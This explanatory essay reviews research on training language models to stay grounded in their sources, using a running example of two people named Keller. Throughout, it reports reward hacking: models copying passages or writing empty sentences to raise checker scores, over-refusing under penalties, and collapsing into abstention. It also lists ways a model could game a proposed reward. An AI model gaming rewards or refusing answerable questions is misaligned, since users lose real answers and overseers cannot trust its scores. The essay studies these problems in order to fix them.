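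A safer design would label each mention separately, as "Keller in A" and "Keller in B", and let the chain join them only through a step that gives evidence they are the same person. That evidence could be a matching date of birth or employer. This step would be tedious for famous people and large companies, so a developer might require it only when the name is common or the claim could harm someone.

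Triples are also a poor format for many facts. "Orrin has wholly owned Marlow since 2019" easily becomes (Orrin, wholly owns, Marlow), which drops the date needed to tell whether the ownership began before the resignation. Rules are even harder to express as triples. A leaflet's warning that people with failing kidneys shouldn't take a drug connects a condition with an instruction, and a single triple has no natural place for the "if". Dalvi and colleagues found that about a third of the steps in a sample of 100 from EntailmentBank applied a rule of this sort. Chains written in full sentences can express such rules, but a program can't compare sentences as mechanically as triples.

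*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that even logically correct steps may have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) examines cases in which a model settles on its answer before writing any reasoning.

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) tested how often a model's written steps affect its answer by changing the model's internal activations and checking whether the answer changed as predicted. In Qwen3-4B, 77 percent of the written steps affected the answer. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, 55 percent did, and the share fell from 68 percent on two-step problems to 30 percent on six-step problems. Larger models may differ, but this decline is concerning for cross-source claims that need long chains of reasoning.

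Whether the sources entail the resignation claim doesn't depend on what happened inside the model, just as a valid proof remains valid if the mathematician guessed the theorem first. But a model that has already chosen its answer may pick only the sources that support it. If another document reported that Orrin sold Marlow in 2023, a chain built from A and C would still look sound at every step. A checker therefore also has to compare the conclusion with the sources the chain leaves out.

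## What happens when a model is trained only to stay supported by its sources?

A model trained only to stay supported by its sources learns to copy them, because a copied sentence nearly always passes a checker. The model can therefore raise its score without getting better at drawing conclusions. In one experiment, the share of supported sentences rose to 99 percent, but the answers shrank to a fifth of their length and contained far fewer of the facts that the questions asked for.

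### Learning from a score

A checker can supply a training signal as well as a test result. The model answers a question from a set of passages, the checker judges each sentence, and the faithfulness reward is the share that pass. For an answer with n sentences,

R = (number of sentences the checker finds supported) / n.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. The usual method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the method compares each one with the rest of the group. If μ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation, answer i has the advantage

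Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ.

Training makes every word of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if negative. Suppose a model writes four answers, and the checker supports 100, 75, 75 and 50 percent of their sentences. The mean is 75 and the standard deviation is about 17.7, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Answers like the first become more likely, and answers like the last become less likely. An older method needed a second model, about as large as the first, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of computing.

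The calculation does not distinguish between a supported sentence carefully inferred from two documents and one pasted from a single document.

### Why copying raises the reward

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, measured how much easier it is for a model to stay supported by its sources when it copies sentences than when it writes its own. They call a sentence copied if at least half its words belong to runs of five or more words that also occur in the source passages, and authored otherwise. Four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters each wrote eight answers per question. Authored sentences lacked support 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones, depending on the collection of questions. In a separate set of answers, human labellers found errors in 12.2 percent of authored sentences and 1.9 percent of copied ones.

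Let s_c be the share of copied sentences that the checker supports, s_a the share of authored ones, and ρ (rho) the share of an answer's sentences that are copied. The reward is then

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a).

On ASQA, a collection of questions with more than one correct answer, the sources supported 84.7 percent of the sentences Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself (s_a) and 95.8 percent of those it copied (s_c), a difference of 11.1 points. If the model copies 40 percent of its sentences, the expected reward is 84.7 + 0.4 × 11.1, or about 89.1 percent. If it copies 90 percent, the expected reward is about 94.7 percent, although the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable than before.

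Pham and colleagues then trained the model on this reward. In the table, "copied words" are words in runs of five or more taken from the passages. A sentence is "empty" if the checker accepts it from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The "empty" column gives the share of these sentences among the authored sentences with support. The last column gives the share of the expected short answers that appeared in the model's text.

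| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | Reward | Copied words | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

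After plain GRPO, 81 percent of the answers contained no authored sentences. But copying can't explain the whole increase in the reward, because by the figures above, even an entirely copied answer would average only 95.8 percent. The rest of the increase presumably came from writing so little, since leaving out a doubtful sentence raises the average of those that remain.

The reward is a more likely cause of the short answers than GRPO's known length bias. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) traces that bias to the original GRPO formula, which divides each answer's contribution by the answer's own length. Pham and colleagues instead divided by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the whole batch.

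Llama-3.1-8B learned a different shortcut. It copied almost nothing and converged on a few uninformative sentences, most often "A film was made." and "A song was released." These received a reward of 99.8 percent, but the expected answers appeared only 0.5 percent of the time.

### Penalties move the problem elsewhere

Developers commonly add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those of the original model. It kept copying at the original level here, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and emptier. Pham and colleagues used the default strength, β = 0.04, and argue that no other value would have solved the problem. In theory, the best model under this penalty writes an answer y with a probability proportional to

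(original probability of y) × exp(R(y)/β).

With β at 0.04, a reward that is 0.1 higher makes an answer about 12 times as likely relative to other answers. Doubling β reduces that factor to 3.5. But the factor is the same whether the extra reward comes from copying or from better reasoning, so raising β to strengthen the penalty weakens the incentive for both.

The other penalty reduces the reward in proportion to the share of copied words, and was set so that a copied sentence would earn no more than one the model wrote itself. Copying fell sharply, but the model then declined almost two thirds of the questions. Its average reward was still 92 percent, so the checker must have accepted most of those refusals as supported. Across all models and collections, 47 percent of the refusals under this penalty were for questions that the passages at least partly answered.

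GRPO makes matters worse by giving every sentence in an answer the same advantage. This makes copied sentences more likely when they appear in high-scoring answers and sound inferences less likely when they appear in low-scoring ones. GRPO would have only weakly favored the sentences a developer wants. Among the sentences whose probability it would have changed, it would have raised the probability of 76 percent of those that were authored, informative and supported, compared with 72 percent of the copied ones and 59 percent of the empty ones.

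### An older trade-off in summarisation

Summarization researchers had found this trade-off years earlier. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) sorted news headlines into four groups by how many of their words came from the article, and trained one model on each group. They used no other method to make the models accurate. The model that copied least took 50 percent of its words from the article, and human judges rated its headlines faithful 72 percent of the time. The model that copied most took 87 percent, and judges rated its headlines faithful 89 percent of the time. When the researchers compared two published methods for improving faithfulness with models that copied just as much, most of the improvement disappeared.

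But the trade-off isn't inevitable. Ladhak and colleagues used human ratings to help choose the best of the four models' headlines for each article, and reached 98 percent faithfulness with only 64 percent of the words copied. The models could write good headlines in fresh wording, but none of them did so consistently.

Training on a checker's verdicts can also help. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, rewarded models for writing one-sentence news summaries that an entailment model accepted. People found 57 percent of the resulting summaries fully attributable to the article, up from 27 percent, and rated them better at covering the important points. But the summaries shrank from about 22 to 18 tokens. In 27 of 60 cases where a summary's verdict changed during training, the model had dropped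 a detail, such as the reason for an arrest. The smallest model wrote summaries half as long as the human ones.

The reward may have worked better on one-sentence summaries because they leave less room for padding or omission than long answers do. The starting point was also poor, because the summaries the models originally learned from often contained facts that weren't in the articles.

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) reports a similar pattern in an audit of deployed search products. More precise citations went together with more copying and with answers that people found less useful.

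One response is to reward informativeness as well. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a model to answer from its own knowledge and checked its claims with web searches. Rewarding accuracy alone made the answers shorter and less detailed. Counting correct facts as well led to a new problem. Asked who Leon Wildes was, a model identified him as an immigration attorney and then recited correct facts about immigration law. The final reward therefore had three parts:

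F/(T + 1) + a × log(1 + F) + b × W.

In the reward, F is the number of correct claims, T is the number of all claims, and a and b are weights. W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's answer and 0 otherwise. The share of correct claims rose by 23 percentage points on average, and the answers contained 23 percent more correct claims. But this reward would probably not prevent copying from supplied passages, because a long relevant extract can score well on all three parts.

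### Crediting only what the model writes

Pham and colleagues' remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit, gives a sentence credit only if it passes three tests. It must not be copied, the checker must not accept it from the question alone, and the checker must find it supported by the passages. If p is the checker's probability that the passages support the sentence, a sentence that passes the first two tests earns

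credit = max(0, 1 − ln p / ln 0.5).

A sentence gets no credit if the checker's probability is 0.5 or lower. Credit then rises to 0.58 at a probability of 0.75, 0.85 at 0.9 and 1 at 1, so a sentence just above 0.5 gets much less credit than one close to 1.

The method also compares sentences instead of answers. It subtracts the mean credit of all the sentences in the group from each sentence's credit, then divides by the standard deviation. Each sentence then has its own advantage, whatever the rest of its answer contains.

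Suppose a user asks what has been happening in the Orrin group's management, and the model writes three sentences based on Sources A and C. Assume the checker labels all three as supported, the last with a probability of 0.9.

| Sentence | Counts as supported | Credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orrin Holdings has wholly owned Marlow Shipping since 2019. | Yes | 0 (copied) | −0.71 |
| The Orrin group has a management. | Yes | 0 (empty) | −0.71 |
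| A finance director in the Orrin group resigned in March 2024. | Yes | 0.85 | +1.41 |

The plain reward for this answer is 100 percent, so GRPO would strengthen all three sentences equally if the other answers scored lower. Authored-Sentence Credit strengthens only the inference. To keep the arithmetic short, this example calculates advantages by comparing only these three sentences, while training compares the sentences from eight answers.

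### Results of the remedy

Pham and colleagues trained the four models on 3,689 questions and tested them on five collections, including three not used in training. A separate judge model, Gemma-4-31B, flagged authored sentences that lacked support, and another checker counted the supported ones. The table shows averages across the five collections.

| Model | Authored sentences without support, before and after | Supported authored sentences per answer, before and after | Refusals, before and after |
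|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7%, 2.9% | 2.2, 3.0 | 4.9%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0%, 5.4% | 2.2, 3.0 | 5.3%, 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9%, 10.9% | 1.1, 1.6 | 4.7%, 0.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9%, 16.1% | 0.9, 1.6 | 4.3%, 2.5% |

Across the 20 combinations of model and collection, the remedy cut the share of unsupported authored sentences by a median of 38 percent and increased supported ones by a median of 46 percent. The other methods reduced the unsupported share by 31 to 36 percent, so the remedy is only slightly more reliable. Its main benefit is that the model keeps writing. With the copying penalty, Qwen3.5-9B had an even lower error rate of 0.9 percent, but it refused 80 percent of the questions.

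Human checks support the improvement but suggest that it may be smaller than the judge model's figures indicate. For each of 250 questions, annotators judged one random authored sentence from each version of Llama-3.1-8B, without knowing which version had written it. They found 33.2 percent of the sentences unsupported before training and 24.8 percent after it, a fall of about a quarter. The judge model's figures for the same collection fell by well over a third.

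Two judge models rated the new answers about equal to the original model's, with win rates of 51 and 49 percent. People preferred the new answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original in 12, a difference that chance could explain. By comparison, answers from the model trained with the KL penalty had a win rate of about 43 percent against the original's with both judge models.

Pham and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time on Qwen3.5-9B. Without the copying test, the model copied 33 percent of its words, compared with 22 percent under the full method and 28 percent before training. Without the test for empty sentences, the error rate on one collection rose from 3.7 to 7.5 percent. Using a single advantage for the whole answer produced more supported sentences but raised the error rate on four of the five collections. Replacing the graded credit with pass or fail raised the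 error rate on all five.

The test for copying only compares strings of words, so a model could learn to pass it by changing every fifth word. This doesn't seem to have happened, because near-copies became rarer in 17 of the 20 combinations. The method also gives no reward for a justified refusal, and the trained models answered many questions that the passages didn't settle. All four models are small, and each competing method had only one training run per model, so the exact margins between methods are less certain than the overall pattern.

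### Conclusions that need several sources

A model can't copy a cross-source claim whole, because no single source contains it. Training on the plain reward therefore discourages such claims even when they are valid. Suppose an answer has three copied sentences, each with a 96 percent chance of passing the checker. The model could add an inference that has an 80 percent chance of passing. Adding the inference lowers the expected reward from 96 to 92 percent.

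Older studies suggest that sentences joining several facts are riskier. Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization*, had people judge summary sentences that merged two sentences of an article. Those written by five systems of the time were faithful in 62 percent of cases, compared with 88 percent for those written by humans. Joining two pieces of similar length end to end worked 83 percent of the time. Replacing a pronoun or description of someone with a description from the other sentence, as when "a J. Keller" becomes "Marlow's former director", worked only 53 percent of the time. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) gives the example of an obituary summary stating that the world's oldest person "has died on March 5, 1898", which was her date of birth.

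Pham and colleagues didn't measure cross-source claims separately. Their most relevant evidence comes from the two collections where they say a model has to compose a good answer instead of assembling it from extracts. The Qwen models trained with the KL penalty refused 44 to 76 percent of the questions in these collections, compared with at most 28 percent elsewhere. These questions were also harder in other ways, so the need to combine sources may not have caused the refusals.

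Authored-Sentence Credit removes the advantage of copying, but it doesn't test whether a sentence needed more than one source. A close paraphrase of one document can receive as much credit as an inference from two, and it usually receives more because the checker gives it a higher confidence score. In one analysis of authored, informative sentences, the checker accepted 91 percent of the third that most resembled a passage and 75 percent of the third that least resembled one.

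Comparing sentences can turn this difference into a penalty. If a group has three paraphrases with a probability of 0.98 each and one valid inference with a probability of 0.8, each paraphrase gets a credit of 0.97, the inference gets 0.68, and the mean is 0.90. The inference is below the mean, so training makes it less likely even though it passed every test. In a group with many copied or unsupported sentences, the mean would be lower and training would make the same inference more likely. The method may therefore encourage inferences early in training and discourage them once the model has learned to paraphrase safely.

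The system also splits long passages into chunks, checks the sentence against each chunk and keeps the highest score. If Source A and Source C end up in different chunks, the claim about the Orrin group gets no credit, just as it fails when an evaluator checks one source at a time.

The first two tests block some invented links. If a user asks why Marlow's former director was fined, a sentence that only repeats the fine gets no credit, because the checker would probably accept it from the question alone. The copying test also catches a splice such as "J. Keller, finance director of Marlow Shipping, received a fine for insider trading in June 2024." Every word belongs to a run of at least five words from A or B, so the sentence counts as copied even though neither source contains it. The error rate for authored sentences would therefore exclude this splice. However, Pham and colleagues also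 used another checker to count unsupported sentences, both copied and authored, and the share fell in 18 of the 20 combinations.

If the same link were reworded, its credit would depend entirely on the checker's verdict. After training in Roit and colleagues' study, the checker accepted 95 percent of the summaries, while people found 57 percent attributable. In one summary, the model called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, which was true but appeared nowhere in the article. Roit and colleagues point out that training can't correct errors the checker doesn't detect. If the checker treats the two Kellers as one person, "Marlow's former director was fined" earns full credit as an authored and informative sentence, and the model learns to write more sentences like it.

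## How can training teach a model when joining sources is justified?

A model can learn when joining sources is justified from pairs of nearly identical questions, where the sources establish a connection in one version and leave it open in the other. Training also needs a reward that depends on what the cited sources support together, and that is lower for an unsupported guess than for admitting that the sources don't settle the question. Researchers have developed these parts separately. They have reported training results for correct answers, citations and report quality, but haven't counted invented links.

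### Questions that only seem to need two sources

Multi-hop questions are meant to depend on facts from several passages, but a model can often answer them without connecting the passages, which makes them less suitable for training than they seem. Suppose the model gets Sources A and C and the question "Which finance director in the Orrin group resigned in March 2024?" Only A mentions a finance director who resigned, so the model can answer "J. Keller" without reading C. It gets the full reward, even though it would have given the same answer if Orrin had never owned Marlow.

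*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi et al., 2020) calls this disconnected reasoning. In one example, the question is which country became independent when the Cold War started. One passage dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another dates India's independence to the same year. If no other passage gives a country's independence date, a model can pick India without finding out when the Cold War started.

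One test has a model answer each question twice, with a different one of the two necessary facts hidden each time, and keeps the answer with the higher confidence. If that answer is right, the model didn't have to connect the two facts, because it never saw them together. XLNet, a large language model at the time, scored 71.9 out of 100 on the HotpotQA question set, but only 17.5 of those points came from connecting facts.

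A reward for correct answers can even favour the shortcut of skipping to the last step. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all k steps right with probability pᵏ. If it skips to the last step, it succeeds with probability r, regardless of how many steps come before. With p at 0.8 and r at 0.7, working through three steps succeeds 51 percent of the time and the shortcut succeeds 70 percent of the time.

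### Pairs that differ in one source

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) is a collection of questions that makes this shortcut harder. The researchers chained simple questions so that the answer to one became part of the next. For instance, answering "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" requires finding that he died in Belfast, that Belfast is in Northern Ireland and that Northern Ireland uses pounds sterling. The researchers looked for chains in which a strong model couldn't answer a later question with the earlier answer hidden. They also removed questions that the model could answer without any passages.

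The bridge had to be the same thing in both passages. A program checked that both mentions had the same type, such as person or place, and that a Wikipedia search for each returned the same first result. A model that links names to Wikipedia pages also had to choose the same page for both. The people who later wrote out the full questions removed only 8 percent of the pairs, so the checks worked well for entities with Wikipedia pages. They would be less reliable for the Kellers, because two people named J. Keller would pass the first two checks. Both have the type "person", and searching for the same name returns the same results.

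The full collection has about 50,000 questions in pairs. Both versions in a pair ask the same question, but one lacks a passage needed to answer it, so the right response to that version is that the passages don't settle it. The researchers can remove every passage that mentions the bridge, so that the model can't get the answer from another passage. A model that relies on the shortcut will tend to give the same answer to both versions and get one of them wrong. Trivedi and colleagues had tried a similar format in 2020, giving a model credit for an answer only if it also recognised the incomplete versions. Training and testing in that format reduced the score a model could reach through disconnected reasoning by 19 points.

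A trainer could build such sets from the Keller sources.

| Sources | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | Was the finance director who resigned in March 2024 part of the Orrin group? | Yes |
| A alone | The same | The sources don't settle it |
| A, and a version of C in which Orrin bought Marlow in May 2024 | The same | No, Marlow joined the group later |
| A and B | Did Marlow's former finance director receive a fine? | The sources don't settle it |
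| A, and a version of B that identifies the fined Keller as Marlow's former finance director | The same | Yes |
| A, and a version of B in which the fined Keller worked as a bank trader from 2015 to June 2024 | The same | That fine went to someone else |

MuSiQue's method produces the pair with and without C. The questions about the fine take more work because someone has to rewrite a source, but they are better practice for avoiding invented links, because with A and B every fact seems to be there and only the identity is missing.

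The pairs can contain shortcuts of their own. When the trainer removes C, the name Orrin disappears from the sources, so a model could learn to abstain whenever a name in the question is missing. It would be safer to replace C with a report that mentions Orrin but not the ownership, such as one about Orrin chartering some of Marlow's ships. MuSiQue includes similar decoys. According to *ConRAG* (2026), each question comes with 20 passages, some of which are deliberately hard to distinguish from the relevant ones.

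The relations need to vary too. *ConRAG* also describes another collection, 2WikiMultiHopQA, which uses 28 rules for combining two relations into a third. For example, a father's father is a grandfather. All of these combinations are valid, so a trainer could add some invalid ones. If two people each know the same third person, for instance, the right answer to whether they know each other would be marked "unsettled".

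### Judging a claim against all its cited text

Evaluators that check sources one at a time give the resignation claim and the fine claim the same score, so a reward based on them would not teach a model the difference. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) is an 8-billion-parameter research agent, first released in November 2025, that writes long answers with citations. Its citation reward avoids this problem by joining all the text that a claim cites and giving it to a judge model.

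For each claim c, the judge assigns two scores. Recall r(c) is 1 if the joined text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly supports it and 0 if it doesn't. Precision p(c) is 1 if the joined text is relevant and 0 if it isn't. A claim without citations gets a precision of 1, and its recall is 1 if the judge thinks it needs no citation and 0 otherwise. The two scores combine into

f(c) = 2 × r(c) × p(c) / (r(c) + p(c)),

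or 0 if both are 0. The reward for the whole answer is

0.6 × (average of f over all claims) + 0.4 × (share of the cited labels that match a retrieved passage).

The scores below apply the formula to the Keller claims by hand, with a judge that doesn't merge the two Kellers.

| Claim | Recall | Precision | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resignation claim, citing A and C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resignation claim, citing only A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
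| Fine claim, citing A and B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Fine claim without citations, if the judge thinks it needs none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The reward is higher for the valid inference, but not by much. An answer containing only the fine claim would still score 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4, or 0.8, because half-supported claims get partial credit and the citations lead to real passages. Without any citations, the answer would lose the 0.4 and score at most 0.6. But in a longer answer with other citations, the fine claim would score higher without its own if the judge treated it as a conclusion that needs none. Adding B to the resignation claim would not lower the score, because the judge rates the relevance of the joined text and not of each source.

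The larger part of the reward is based on written criteria for each question, and citations supplement it. During training, a language model compares several of the agent's answers and writes new criteria that separate the good ones from the bad. Shao and colleagues point out that negative criteria can penalise an agent for copying passages word for word to raise its citation score. Their instructions include an example criterion against confusing correlation with causation, which is similar to the error in the motive claim. Such criteria help only if the model that writes them detects the problem.

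DR Tulu averaged 65.6 points on four tests of long answers, up from 53.9 before reinforcement learning and slightly above OpenAI's Deep Research at 64.9. On a test about scientific literature, its citation precision rose from 65 to 91 percent and its citation recall from 52 to 72 percent. It's unclear how much of this came from the citation reward. The researchers split one training run after 650 steps and continued it to step 1,300 with and without that reward. The average score was 60.6 with it and 61.2 without it. Since both versions had received the reward for the first 650 steps, the agent may already have learned what it could from the reward.

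None of these results shows whether the agent's cross-source claims were valid. The closest measure comes from 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, where a judge model looked for at least one statement about how several sources relate. An invented relation could also satisfy that criterion.

### Criteria from a tree of evidence

*DR Tulu* starts with a question, and a model then works out what a good answer should contain. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order. It starts with a topic, which a model splits into narrower questions, retrieving documents for each one. The model splits those questions again, up to three levels below the topic. The resulting trees average about 54 questions, with the most specific ones as leaves. A model then selects about five leaves, combines them into one research question and writes about seven grading criteria. A second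 model checks the question and criteria, and revises or discards them.

About 58 percent of the criteria are factual and come with supporting documents. The rest are logical criteria, which cover whether the report makes a certain comparison, synthesis or conclusion, and have no documents attached. For the Keller sources, a factual criterion might be that the report mentions the resignation in March 2024, and a logical one that it relates the resignation to the Orrin group. If the tree also contained B, a criterion could be "explains how the fine relates to the resignation". An agent could satisfy it by inventing a motive, and the judge would have no attached document to check the motive against.

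These criteria make up half of the reward. Citations and format count for 20 percent each, and the number of searches for 10 percent. The citation part follows *DR Tulu*, and its instructions to the judge define full support as cited text that contains "most information" in the statement and is almost identical to it. A copied sentence meets this definition more easily than an inference such as the resignation claim.

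The resulting agent averaged 68.3 points on three tests, compared with 68.2 for DR Tulu, and its reinforcement learning took about 750 hours on graphics processors instead of 9,700. To test the criteria directly, the researchers took 750 reports and replaced three to five facts in each, such as names and dates, with plausible errors. Under the tree-based criteria, the original scored higher than the altered version in 94 percent of cases, compared with 87 percent for criteria that a model wrote from the question and some search results. This is good evidence that the method detects wrong details, but it doesn't show whether the method detects invented links, where the details are right.

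Zhu and colleagues compared different ways of writing the criteria but kept the same mix of rewards, so they didn't test the citation part separately.

### Training on broken chains

Training can also show a model where a chain of reasoning goes wrong. Kwon and colleagues trained their step-by-step verifier on chains with inserted errors, and *CECOR* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses inserted errors to train a model that repairs claims. It splits a correct claim that depends on several documents into steps, changes one step, and uses a model to turn the altered steps back into a fluent sentence. This produces pairs of wrong claims and their corrections without anyone having to write them by hand.

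One test case contained the false claim that José Echegaray had a narrower range of professions than Graham Swift. The evidence described Echegaray as an engineer and mathematician, among other things, and Swift as a writer. The trained model corrected the claim by changing the name to Swift, which required comparing facts about both men.

Training on such pairs was the first stage. In the second, the model corrected wrong claims from existing collections and received a reward for agreeing with the evidence, staying close to the original claim and writing fluently. On claims from the HOVER collection, a version with 3 billion parameters scored 0.45 after the first stage and 0.83 after the second, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-4o-mini assigned these scores, and it had also supplied the reward during training. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, both models scored 0.80, and with Gemini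 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini led by 0.85 to 0.80. The small model therefore roughly matches GPT-4o-mini on this task, a good result for its size. The test errors came from the same procedure as the training errors, which may have made them easier to correct.

The method largely misses invented links because its filter keeps an altered claim only if the evidence contradicts it. A and B don't contradict the fine claim, so the filter would discard it. A model trained this way learns to correct statements that the sources refute, but gets few or no examples of statements that the sources neither support nor refute.

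*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) has a similar limitation. The model being trained first answers the simpler questions that come with MuSiQue, in order, as intermediate steps. Later it has to answer the whole question directly from the passages. This could teach it to combine facts, but the training and test questions all have answers, so the model gets no practice in recognising when it shouldn't combine them.

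### Making abstention worthwhile

Even a model that detects the gap between A and B may have an incentive to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual grading encourages guessing, because a right answer earns 1 point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess therefore never scores less than abstaining and sometimes scores more. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. Letting the model search for documents doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess can still earn a higher score than abstaining when the search finds nothing conclusive.

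They propose giving 0 for abstaining and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. For t = 0.75 the deduction is 3. (Their own list of examples gives 2 at this threshold, which doesn't match the formula.) A model that is right with probability p then has an expected score of

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3,

which is above 0 only if p is more than 0.75.

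When answers must be based on sources, the grader has to mark whether the sources support a claim, not just whether it is true. Suppose that the two Kellers are the same person, and that a model with only A and B considers this 80 percent likely. If the grader accepts any true statement, asserting the claim about the fine has an expected score of 0.2, so the model should assert it. The penalty discourages only unlikely links, so the model is still rewarded for asserting a likely one that the sources don't establish. To prevent that, the grader has to accept "the sources don't settle it" as the right answer for A and B.

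Several groups have trained models with rewards of this kind. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 50 percent. GRPO only compares rewards within a group of answers, so it can't favour abstentions over wrong answers if both get the same reward. If the reward for abstaining is between those for wrong and right answers, GRPO favours abstentions over wrong answers and right answers over abstentions.

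The same comparison can teach a model to stop answering. If it produces three wrong answers and one abstention, the average reward is −0.75, so the abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. Many groups look like this early in training, when right answers are rare. *KARL* (2026) describes how the model then abstains more and more, until every response in a group is an abstention. The rewards are then all equal, so the model stops learning. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues.

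The size of the reward for abstaining has to suit the model. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested different reward sizes on multiple-choice medical questions. With a reward of 0.3, Qwen-3-4B answered "I don't know" 41 percent of the time, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5 to 10.3 percent. With the same reward, the smaller Granite-3.3-2B abstained on every question. On open-ended questions, rewarding abstention didn't reduce wrong answers, mainly because the models said "I don't know" too rarely at the start for training to reinforce it.

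Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, report the results most relevant to cross-source claims. They trained a search agent with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Wrong answers earned 0, and abstaining earned a small reward. When they trained the agent from scratch, a reward of only 0.05 led it to refuse 99.9 percent of questions. Refusing takes one step, while answering takes several searches and often fails.

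They then made the reward depend on the question. Before this training, they estimate the probability p that the agent answers a question correctly. The starting reward for abstaining is

1 − p^γ,

where γ is a setting between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.2, abstaining earns 0.13 on a question the agent gets right half the time and 0.45 on one it gets right only 5 percent of the time. The reward also falls when the agent refuses more often than expected and rises when it refuses less often.

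This worked fairly well for an agent that had first learned from 5,000 examples of a stronger model's searches. The agent refused about 19 percent of the questions, and the share of its answers that were right rose from 56 to 66 percent. Its correct answers fell only from 55 to 53 percent of all questions. But p measures how hard a question is for the agent, not whether the sources settle it. The agent could learn to refuse a difficult but valid inference and to answer an easy question with a plausible guess.

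Zhang and colleagues also tried adding unanswerable questions to the training data, with unpredictable results. When these made up 30 percent of the training questions, an agent trained from scratch refused more than half of all test questions, while the agent with prior examples refused fewer than 2 percent. The unanswerable questions weren't paired with answerable versions, so the experiment doesn't show how well pairs like MuSiQue's would work.

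### A combined reward for four answers

The reward below combines these ideas. It is untested, and its numbers only illustrate how the incentives would work. Suppose the training questions need several sources, and a checker reads all the cited sources together. Like Authored-Sentence Credit, the reward gives little for copying, but it also distinguishes claims that need one source from claims that need several.

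| Answer | Why it gets this reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "A finance director in the Orrin group resigned in March 2024", citing A and C | Supported, and needs both sources | 1 |
| "If the two Kellers are the same person, Marlow's former finance director received a fine", citing A and B | Supported, but depends on a stated premise that the sources leave open | 0.5 |
| "Orrin Holdings has wholly owned Marlow Shipping since 2019", citing C | Supported, but copied from one source | 0.2 |
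| "Marlow's former director was fined", citing A and B | Not supported | −3 |

Asserting a claim outright has an expected reward of 4q − 3, where q is the probability that the checker will accept it. This is better than abstaining, which earns 0, if q is above 75 percent. To be better than stating the premise, which earns a safe 0.5, q must be above 87.5 percent. A model that was 80 percent sure of a link would therefore do best to mark it as uncertain.

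A model could exploit this reward in at least two ways. Copying any sentence earns more than abstaining, so when the sources don't settle a question, the model could quote something irrelevant. To prevent this, the reward for copying would have to depend on whether the sentence helps answer the question. The model could also join two facts without drawing a conclusion from them, as in "Keller resigned in March 2024, and Orrin has owned Marlow since 2019." This sentence needs both sources and would earn 1.

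The reward for stating a premise is even easier to abuse, because the model could write "if" sentences that are trivially true but still insinuate something. A trainer could require the answer to cite specific evidence for the premise, such as the matching initial and surname, but a judge would then have to decide how much evidence is enough.

The model could also leave out a source that contradicts its conclusion, so the checker should read everything the model retrieved, including sources the answer doesn't cite.

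Training could also reinforce the checker's mistakes. If the checker accepts a certain kind of invented link 30 percent of the time, asserting such links has an expected reward of −1.8, and the model should learn to avoid them. But if the checker accepts them more than 75 percent of the time, asserting them has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Paired questions offer some protection, because the trainer has written or altered the sources and knows the right answer without relying on the checker.
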